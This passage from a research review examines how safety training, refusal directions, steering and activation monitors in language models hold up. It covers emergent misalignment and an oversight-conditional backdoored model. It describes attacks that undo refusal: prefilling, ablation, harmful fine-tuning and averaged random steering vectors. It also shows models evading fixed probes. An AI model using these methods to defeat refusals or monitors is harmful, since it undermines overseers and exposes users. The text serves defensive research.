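$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the models make the same prediction. If there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives the refusing one a probability of 99% while the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.1. In both the Llama and the Gemma models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

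The usual training data make this likely. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, and hardly ever in the middle of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what it would write after one.

Qi and colleagues linked several weaknesses to this shallowness. The chat models almost never gave harmful answers on their own, but did so more than half the time when given enough of a harmful answer to continue. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. As a remedy, the researchers proposed training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

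Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's activations still show that an answer is harmful long after the answer has begun. The signal is weak at the answer's ordinary tokens but becomes clear if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model can continue a harmful answer even though the information needed to stop is available.

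Safety training that is shallow in this sense need not depend on one direction. A model could have five independent routes to a refusal and use all of them only at the first token. But the two weaknesses may be related. Coalson and Hong also tested training on answers that turn from harm to refusal, and it cut the rate of harmful answers after ablation from 92% to 2% in Llama 3 8B and from 91% to 1.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

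A general reluctance to answer could explain part of this improvement. After the training, those two models answered only 26% and 40% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, down from 98%. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them, and ablation still made it give harmful answers 42.5% of the time.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusal. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for wiping out humanity. Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

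Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusal because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B but saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

Anna Soligo and colleagues then asked whether different narrow datasets change a model in the same way. In each fine-tuned model, they took the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Ablating a direction found in one fine-tuned model also suppressed misaligned behaviour in others.

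This may be evidence that fine-tuning moves a model along directions that are already easy, but the datasets may also have applied similar pressures to begin with. The kernel from the refusal example, with 5s on its diagonal and 3s elsewhere, shows how easy directions could make the changes similar. If two datasets apply the pressures (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common, the network's outputs move by (5, 3) and (3, 5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.88. If the pressures are instead (2, 1) and (1, 2), they already have a similarity of 0.8, so the changes would be alike even in a network with no easy directions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need datasets that differ more.

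### Does all bad data lead to the same direction?

The medical, financial and sports datasets all pair a request for advice with a bad answer, so Li and colleagues added a dataset of insecure code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from the medical and financial datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.77, averaged across layers. The direction from insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with the medical direction and 0.18 with the financial one.

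The directions also did not transfer between models. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the model trained on insecure code instead raised it to 15.28%.

Format seems to account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as short computer functions without changing its content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from this version had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the original. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

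One of their comparisons, however, supports the idea of an easy direction. They also trained a model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and its direction had a similarity of 0.80 to the medical one, even though the two subjects have little in common. The low similarities for code may be partly an artefact. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that models trained on insecure code give answers that are more code-like as well as more harmful, so a difference in means could also pick up the coding style.

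Other studies found convergence in different parts of the network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* ranked 368 attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B by how much they moved activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all of the medical, financial and sports versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13%, and from 42% to 11%, while replacing random heads had little effect. This test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets have the same format. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes from different datasets are also similar, and that models with weights halfway between those of two misaligned models are still harmful.

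A better test of the easy-direction idea is whether the original model's activations predict the effects of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used those activations to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful the answers became.

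Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a model on risky financial advice without making it broadly misaligned. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, but no run learned the data equally well while behaving much better elsewhere. They cite later work by Soligo and colleagues showing that broad misalignment is easier for training to reach than narrow misalignment, and more stable once reached. We would expect this if the broad solution lies along a direction that is easy to learn.

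Pretraining could have supplied such a direction, because the web contains many stories about villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that can steer a model towards misalignment. The pretraining documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open models. Steering a single feature could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. These results fit the hypothesis that fine-tuning changes the strength of features the model learned in pretraining.

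But the fine-tuned models do not simply act evil on every prompt. Li and colleagues compared them with models that had only been told to act evil, whose harmfulness had no consistent relation to a prompt's distance from the training data (average correlation −0.08). *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads most easily to prompts with the same kind of task, such as tutoring, even when the subject changes.

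### Replications with mixed results

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, with eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test prompts on the subject of the training data. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 100%. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may have inflated its score. Fine-tuning may have had less effect on Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design, because the method adjusted the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

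The kind of misbehaviour varied too. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions used in the original work. In 68% of these pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. If every dataset pushed a model along a single misalignment direction, two models with the same score should misbehave in much the same ways.

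Rao and colleagues found that details of the training data can create misleading results. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even after more training on risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent link between misbehaviour and the sudden turns in weight space that earlier work had reported.

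These results support a limited version of the easy-direction claim. The original model strongly influences how bad training data generalises, and datasets with a similar format often lead to a shared direction. But not all bad data leads to the same misalignment direction.

### Training several routes to refusal

If one direction is a weak point, developers could train a model to have several. Coalson and Hong call ordinary refusal "fail-open", because the model complies when one part of the mechanism fails. They want refusal to be "fail-closed", meaning that the model would still refuse after such a failure.

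Their training repeats a loop ten times. In each round, they use gradient search to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction on the list is ablated. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, this changes each activation to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - QQ^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}.$$

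The model can lower its loss only by learning another way to refuse. A separate loss term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

After ten rounds, only the first five of Llama 3 8B's ten directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Five of the ten, each added by itself, made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, and three of those made it refuse more than 90%. Ablating all ten raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, so something else must also have been producing refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest a nonlinear mechanism. When they instead ablated only the newest direction during training, the model learned directions that depended on one another, and ablating all ten raised the rate of harmful answers to 97%.

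Spreading refusal over several directions helps only if attacks don't suppress them all together. An attack that disabled each of five directions half the time would disable all five about 3% of the time if they failed independently, but half the time if they always failed together. The real attacks fell between these cases. Two of them suppressed the first two directions by more than half, but the next three by only 25% to 45%.

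The table shows the average success rate of six jailbreaks and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Harmless prompts answered, before | Harmless prompts answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
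| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

The main drawback was that the models became less helpful, answering 80% of these harmless prompts on average after training, down from 92%. There were only 50 prompts, so the figures for single models are rough. The models still complied with ordinary instructions at least 96% of the time. Developers can adjust this balance by changing how much weight training gives to harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, giving them no weight cut overall compliance to 41%, while doubling their usual weight raised it to 94.5% but allowed slightly more jailbreaks.

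### How well it holds up against adaptive attacks

A defence that resists old attacks can still fail against one designed for it, so Coalson and Hong optimised the prompts for three of the six jailbreaks directly against each defended model. None of the three succeeded more than 4% of the time. An attack that tries up to 7,200 random variations of each request succeeded more often, on 14% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 12% to Gemma 2 2B, compared with 98% and 82% before the training.

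However, these attacks used their usual objectives. Coalson and Hong did not test whether an attacker who understood the defence could find prompts that suppress all the active directions at once.

The training also helped against a fresh ablation. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the difference-in-means direction no longer produced any harmful answers, but ablating a direction found by gradient search still produced them 17% of the time. Someone with the weights could also combine directions or fine-tune the model, and the experiments did not test later fine-tuning.

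Spreading refusal over several directions also did not always help models refuse once an answer had begun. When the start of a harmful answer was already in place, the average rate of harmful completions fell from 50% to 22%, but in Llama 3 8B it remained above 83%, even though this model had the best results against jailbreaks.

It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from having several directions. Jailbreaks succeeded on average 2.1% of the time against models trained to withstand harmful disturbances to their activations, and 1.6% of the time against models given fail-closed training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fail-closed training was clearly better at preserving helpfulness.

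### Comparing training methods

Standard post-training methods also differ in how brittle they leave a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from chosen and rejected responses as DPO does. The researchers applied each method to three base models and tested the resulting models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In each cell, the first figure is the share of jailbreaks that succeeded and the second is the share of harmless prompts refused.

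| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48% / 60% | 44% / 36% | 35% / 62% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45% / 43% | 39% / 1% | 37% / 24% |
| ORPO | 22% / 34% | 3% / 32% | 19% / 32% |

ORPO resisted jailbreaks best in every model but refused about a third of harmless prompts. Reasoning reduced mistaken refusals everywhere but had little effect on how often these jailbreaks worked. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and therefore used different examples. The prompts also came from a fixed collection, so nobody adapted them to the models.

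The researchers tested how concentrated refusal was by swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time. In Llama, SFT left a single attention head with an outsized effect, while ORPO spread the effects more widely. In Gemma, both methods spread the effects fairly evenly over the components tested, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44% of the time after SFT and 3% after ORPO. So spreading refusal over many components isn't enough to make it robust.

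Spreading refusal across many heads can also make it harder to adjust. In the Gemma model trained with SFT, steering the most influential head had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. Steering whole layers worked better. In the ORPO version, steering whole layers cut mistaken refusals from 31% to 20% with only a slight rise in successful jailbreaks.

The researchers conclude that no method they tested can spread refusal across multiple directions, keep safety separate from ability, and allow small, precise corrections all at once. They call this a trilemma, but testing three methods on three models can't show that the goals are incompatible. A method designed to achieve all three might succeed.

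### Making good behaviour costly to change

The bow-tie suggests another defence, called entrenchment. Evolution rarely changes the middle of a biological bow-tie, because too much else depends on it. If a model's useful abilities depended on its good behaviour in the same way, anyone who removed the good behaviour would damage the model.

The kernel shows how much protection this could give. Suppose the two outputs are now refusing harmful requests and answering well, and the kernel still has 5s on the diagonal and 3s elsewhere. Training only against refusal applies the pressure (−1, 0) and moves the outputs by (−5, −3), so the answers get worse too. But an attacker can also train on good answers. The pressure (−5, 3) moves the outputs by (−16, 0), which lowers refusal and leaves answer quality unchanged. For the same total pressure, refusal then falls about half as fast as it would if the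 two outputs weren't linked.

If the link were much stronger, the attacker would need more pressure. With off-diagonal entries of 4.9, for example, the attacker would need about 35 times as much as with no link. Only a perfect link would make the change impossible, and then no training could separate the two.

Current models seem far from such entrenchment. Ablating the refusal direction leaves other abilities mostly intact, so little else depends on it. Safe behaviour seemed to persist in Rao and colleagues' experiment, which might have been a case of entrenchment, but the behaviour disappeared once the answers had similar lengths.

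Behaviour learned in pretraining may be more entrenched than behaviour learned in safety training. Ji and others, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Good behaviour might therefore last longer if developers taught it during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues mention early evidence that what a model learns about AI in pretraining still influences its behaviour after later training.

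In a more modest approach, Qi and colleagues limited how far later fine-tuning could change the probabilities of an answer's first tokens, which made safety training more persistent. This is useful for a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, because the company chooses the training objective. It does not stop someone who has the weights and can choose a different objective.

### Can a model be hard to corrupt and easy to correct?

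Entrenchment makes mistakes hard to change, as well as good behaviour. In the kernel example, a developer who wanted to reduce mistaken refusals would face the same resistance as an attacker. After fail-closed training, Llama 2 7B answered fewer than half of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts. If its refusals were also deeply entrenched, this would be hard to fix.

Because models are currently easy to change, they are also easier to repair. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* finds that further training on good examples reduced emergent misalignment to almost zero in most cases, whatever task had caused it. Making models resist bad fine-tuning could slow this kind of repair.

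Biologists have studied a similar conflict between robustness and evolvability. If most mutations don't affect an organism, selection would seem to have little new variation to act on. In 2008, Andreas Wagner showed that RNA can be both robust and evolvable, if we distinguish a single sequence from the shape it folds into.

For a single sequence, robustness does conflict with access to new shapes. A sequence of 30 letters has 90 possible single mutations, because each letter can change to any of three others. If 80 of them leave the shape unchanged, at most ten new shapes are one mutation away. If only 40 do, there could be 50. But many sequences fold into a robust shape, so a population can spread out among them without losing it. Sequences that are far apart have different new shapes nearby. A population spread over 100 robust sequences might have up to 1,000 new shapes within reach, even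 though each sequence has only ten.

This helps less with AI models, because a deployed model is one network and so resembles the single sequence, where Wagner found a conflict. Developers could train many models that behave alike and choose the one that is easiest to correct, but it might also be the easiest to corrupt. Developers also want to correct the model themselves while preventing others from making harmful changes, and Wagner's result does not address that difference.

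It is hard to structure a network so that its developer can retrain it easily but others can't, because a training step has the same effect whoever carries it out. Developers can instead control access, for example by keeping the weights private, which lets a company correct the model freely while limiting how customers fine-tune it. Once the weights are public, everyone else can also use any property that makes the model easier for its developer to correct.

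## How reliable are these directions as safety tools?

Developers can also use control directions to push a running model away from bad behaviour, steer it during fine-tuning so that it doesn't pick up an unwanted trait, or monitor for signs of misuse. A safety tool has to meet a higher standard than the refusal experiments did. It should work on nearly every input, have few side effects, and keep working after the model changes.

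### Steering that goes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) warned early on, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, that average results hide a lot of variation. They used differences in means to compute a steering vector for each of 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality and views. Each question had one answer that showed a trait and one that didn't. They added each vector to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, scaled by multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait. A question's steerability is the slope of this preference as the multiplier increases. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

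For every behaviour, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and for several behaviours this happened on almost half of them. Steering worked fairly well for willingness to accept correction. For a preference for immediate rewards, the questions split into two groups that responded differently to steering.

Part of the variation came from the labels on the answers. Tan and colleagues had balanced how often "A" or "B", and "Yes" or "No", marked the answer that showed the trait, but the models were still easier to steer towards some labels than others. Which labels were easier differed between behaviours.

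The steering vectors usually kept working when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's message, though less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and changed prompts. This is a problem for safety, because developers most need steering when a model behaves unusually.

### Predicting success from the training examples

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which behaviours will steer well. For each training question $i$, let $\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i$ be the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector $\mathbf{s}$ is the average of these differences. Braun's measure of agreement is their average cosine similarity with $\mathbf{s}$:

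$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{s}}{|\boldsymbol{\Delta}_i|\,|\mathbf{s}|}$$

Suppose the differences for two questions are (3, 4) and (3, −4). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that average. If both differences were (3, 0), the average would be the same, but each cosine similarity would be 1.

Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the vector. A developer can check both before steering, because the checks need only the training examples. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, as with the curved representations of weekdays. Other causes would also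 lower the agreement, such as a set of questions that mixes several distinct behaviours.

The size of a vector seems to be a poor guide to whether steering will succeed. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found no correlation (−0.045) between success and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples. This need not contradict Braun's result, because size and agreement are separate properties. In the example above, the average difference has a length of 3 in both cases, even though the agreement differs. The consistency of the examples seems to be a more promising guide, but Braun's evidence comes from one older model and multiple-choice answers, so it needs repeating on free text.

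### Which behaviours steer well?

Bas and Novak had another language model score how strongly each answer showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100. Steering scored 91 for personality traits and 71 for misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, slightly more than prompting the same model (88 and 69). Steering scored much lower than prompting on social types such as pirates (67 against 89) and public figures such as Marie Curie (51 against 89).

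A single fixed steering push may carry too little information to specify a particular person. Another suggested explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, but the model already had the knowledge, since a prompt was enough to bring it out. The ranking is also uncertain, because in a separate test of different steering strengths, social types and formatting rules reached the highest scores, while personality and misalignment peaked lower.

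Steering made answers worse in every category. Coherence scores averaged 49, compared with about 88 for prompting, and the answers often strayed from the question. As steering strength increased, the trait first became more pronounced, then faded as the text became incoherent.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge gave each answer zero to two points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

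| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.62 | not tested |
| One direction trained to detect and steer | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.94 |

Differences in means and probes detected concepts as well as any other method but steered badly, so detection accuracy is again a poor guide to how well a direction steers. The trained direction steered more than twice as well as the difference in means, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how researchers find a direction, not from using only one. Most of AxBench's concepts were specific topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which are closer to Bas and Novak's public figures than to a general disposition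 such as refusal. The benchmark may therefore understate how well steering works for safety.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* argues that telling a deceptive model to be honest may achieve nothing, whereas steering acts on its activations directly. The method was tested on a model trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Gradient search on one prompt where the model behaved well produced a vector, and subtracting it turned 83% of the model's harmful choices into harmless ones. This was the best of several vectors, and how well they worked depended on the prompt used to find them. The model had also learned a single artificial rule, which may be easier to reverse than deception that arises on its own.

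### Harmless pushes can weaken refusal

Steering can also weaken safeguards it wasn't meant to affect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave chat models 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Adding a vector in a random direction raised compliance to 1–13%, depending on the model and the prompt.

Vectors with a harmless meaning were no safer than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that 817 of 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B made the model comply with at least one harmful request. Averaged over all the requests, the features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time, the same rate as random vectors, but they did so 1 to 4 percentage points more often on a request for bomb-making instructions. When steered with a feature for "brand identity" through a public service at its default settings,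 the model said that it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one.

A developer can't easily screen out the dangerous features, because each one breaks different requests. The worst feature broke only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that broke requests in one category was not much more likely to break requests in another.

### How close is refusal to its threshold?

A refusal rate of 100% shows that every request is on the safe side of the threshold, but not by how much. The margin can be roughly estimated from the random vectors, which in the main Llama test were each 0.75 times as long as a typical activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector's cosine similarity with any fixed direction is usually around 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector therefore moved an activation along the refusal direction by only about 0.75 × 0.016 = 1.2% of the activation's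 length.

If refusal depended on that component alone, and every request had the same margin, the 4.6% compliance rate would imply a margin of about 2% of the activation's length. But the margins differ between requests. Llama complied with 13% of requests involving fraud or deception, but only 0.1% of those involving economic harm.

Korznikov and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that steering disrupts how the middle layers form a refusal. They point out that the harmful features had almost no cosine similarity with a known refusal direction. However, this doesn't rule out a thin margin, because a margin of 2% would require a similarity of only about −0.03. The length of the push could also matter, because normalisation after a push this long shrinks every existing signal, including refusal, to about 80% of its size.

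Another of their experiments suggests that the successful random vectors have something in common. They averaged 20 vectors that had made the model comply with the bomb-making request, then tested the result on the other 99 requests. On average, it worked about four times as often as a random vector. In Falcon3 7B, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, although in one of the Qwen models the averaged vector did worse. A small shared component would explain the gain. If each of the 20 vectors has a similarity of 0.03 with some direction that weakens refusal, their sum has a component of 0.6 along that direction and a length of about √20 = 4.5. The similarity rises to 0.13 because the unrelated parts mostly cancel.

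A small change in a model's activations seems to be enough to undo at least some refusals, though researchers haven't established whether that change lies along the refusal direction or along others. Offering steering to customers is also likely to lead to misuse, because the averaging attack doesn't require access to the weights.

### Steering in frontier models

Anthropic has used steering to test its models. *Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that its researchers found Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of being evaluated over the course of post-training, and steered along features related to evaluation to study the effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes similar experiments, including one in which steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

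If a model behaves worse when researchers steer it to suppress its awareness of being tested, the change may reflect how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. But steering with any vector of that size, even a random one, might have weakened its safeguards. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.

Anthropic also considered steering as a safeguard on user requests to Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which described hidden limits on requests to help develop frontier language models. It listed steering vectors among the methods, along with changed prompts and fine-tuning. Two days after releasing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a different safeguard, which hands such requests to an older Claude model. The episode shows that a leading lab saw steering as a practical option,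 but gives no evidence of how well steering worked.

### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues developed persona vectors, which are directions for controlling character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Bas and Novak followed their method, using five prompts that encourage a trait and five that discourage it, each combined with 20 questions. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations under the two kinds of prompt. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that such vectors can form early in pretraining. The method sometimes fails for traits that a model resists showing, but *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work in these cases.

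Developers can use a persona vector to flag training data. For example, if the answers in a dataset lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on that dataset should make the model more sycophantic.

A developer who still wants to train on the data can use preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. Suppose fitting the examples requires a sycophancy component of 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 4. If the developer adds 3 with the vector, the weights need to supply only 1 more, and after the developer removes the vector, the model is at 2 instead of 5. The method works less well if the vector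 captures only part of what the examples teach, because the weights still have to learn the rest.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the trait after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering.

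| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 70% |

The method therefore reduced the traits but rarely came close to preventing them. It hardly affected general knowledge or coherence, which is why Chen and Arditi had recommended it, but it did change how often the models refused requests. On one benchmark of harmful requests, using the hallucination vector cut the share that succeeded from 61% to 22% in Llama, from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model, and from 91% to 6% in the larger one.

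Much of this was probably repair, because the hallucination data had weakened refusal. A hallucinating model gives an answer when it should say it doesn't know, so the hallucination vector may include a general tendency to answer instead of declining. That tendency would also affect how the model responds to harmful requests.

Some side effects were bad. The sycophancy vector raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 8% to 12% in Llama. In the larger Qwen model, that rate stayed at 48%, but compliance with unsafe prompts on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise, but the disagreement between benchmarks shows the risk of relying on one.

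Reinforcement learning can also make the effects of steering last. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering to vary a model's behaviour during training, so that the change persists without a steering vector at run time.

### Penalising a direction can hide the trait

If we penalise a model during training whenever its activations move along the unwanted direction, the model can lower the penalty without changing its behaviour. The probe in the earlier example subtracts an activation's second number, text length, from its first, which mixes text length with the concept. Training against this probe could raise the second number, which would lower the score but leave the concept in the first number, where the later layers can use it.

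*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this kind of evasion in practice. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction ablated, and an early Mistral model with little safety training. They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless answers, then fine-tuned each model to lower the probe's score on that model's answers. When they kept the probe fixed, it soon classified the activations as harmless, but harmful behaviour levelled off at a high rate.

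Updating the probe after every training step worked much better. The probe kept tracking the harmful signal as training shifted it, and harmful answers fell substantially. In Qwen3 14B, the same method made answers more honest. Each chosen model kept at least 95% of its original performance on general tests, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before.

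The retrained models rarely learned to refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama model described a chicken recipe as a "bomb dish". It was robust to attacks that remove a refusal direction, as one would expect if its safety doesn't depend on refusing. But a model can reinterpret a request without recognising that it's dangerous, and doing so could confuse people with legitimate questions.

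These results are evidence against a rule that developers should never train on signals from a model's activations. They don't show that the practice is always safe, because updating the probe required labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know about a hidden trait wouldn't have.

### Do monitors survive an update?

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a monitor unreliable, even when the training doesn't penalize the direction the monitor uses. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. Each probe was graded on how often it scored an example of the target higher than an example without it.

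Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the score by five percentage points or more in only about 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of tests, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for probes for harmful requests and 8% for probes that tell unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

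*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning matters much more than quantisation. But it casts doubt on the stability of that last probe, because it found that, on the same set of prompts, training on as few as 256 refusal examples could lower a probe's score by eight points.

These results are compatible with those of Cao and colleagues, because Duan's probes read the last token of the formatted prompt, and fine-tuning also weakened Cao and colleagues' probes at that position. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of their accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the signal without erasing it. In Duan's repair tests, correcting for the shift in activations fixed all 111 failed probes that needed it, without new labels. Developers can therefore keep using such monitors if they recheck them after every fine-tuning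 run.

### Monitors in use

Google already runs activation monitors in a deployed model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed, whereas checking every conversation with a second model of similar size could double the computation.

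Kramár and colleagues found that a single direction was not enough for long inputs. The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a few high scores. If ten tokens each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 50-token prompt but 0.005 in a 10,000-token one. They built small nonlinear probes that instead take the highest score, or the highest average over a short window. Their best system also passes an input to a language model when the probe's score is inconclusive, which happened for about 8% of inputs. This system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the difference is uncertain.

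These probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes other obstacles to wider use. Legitimate security work can look much like an attack, and scoring every token is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

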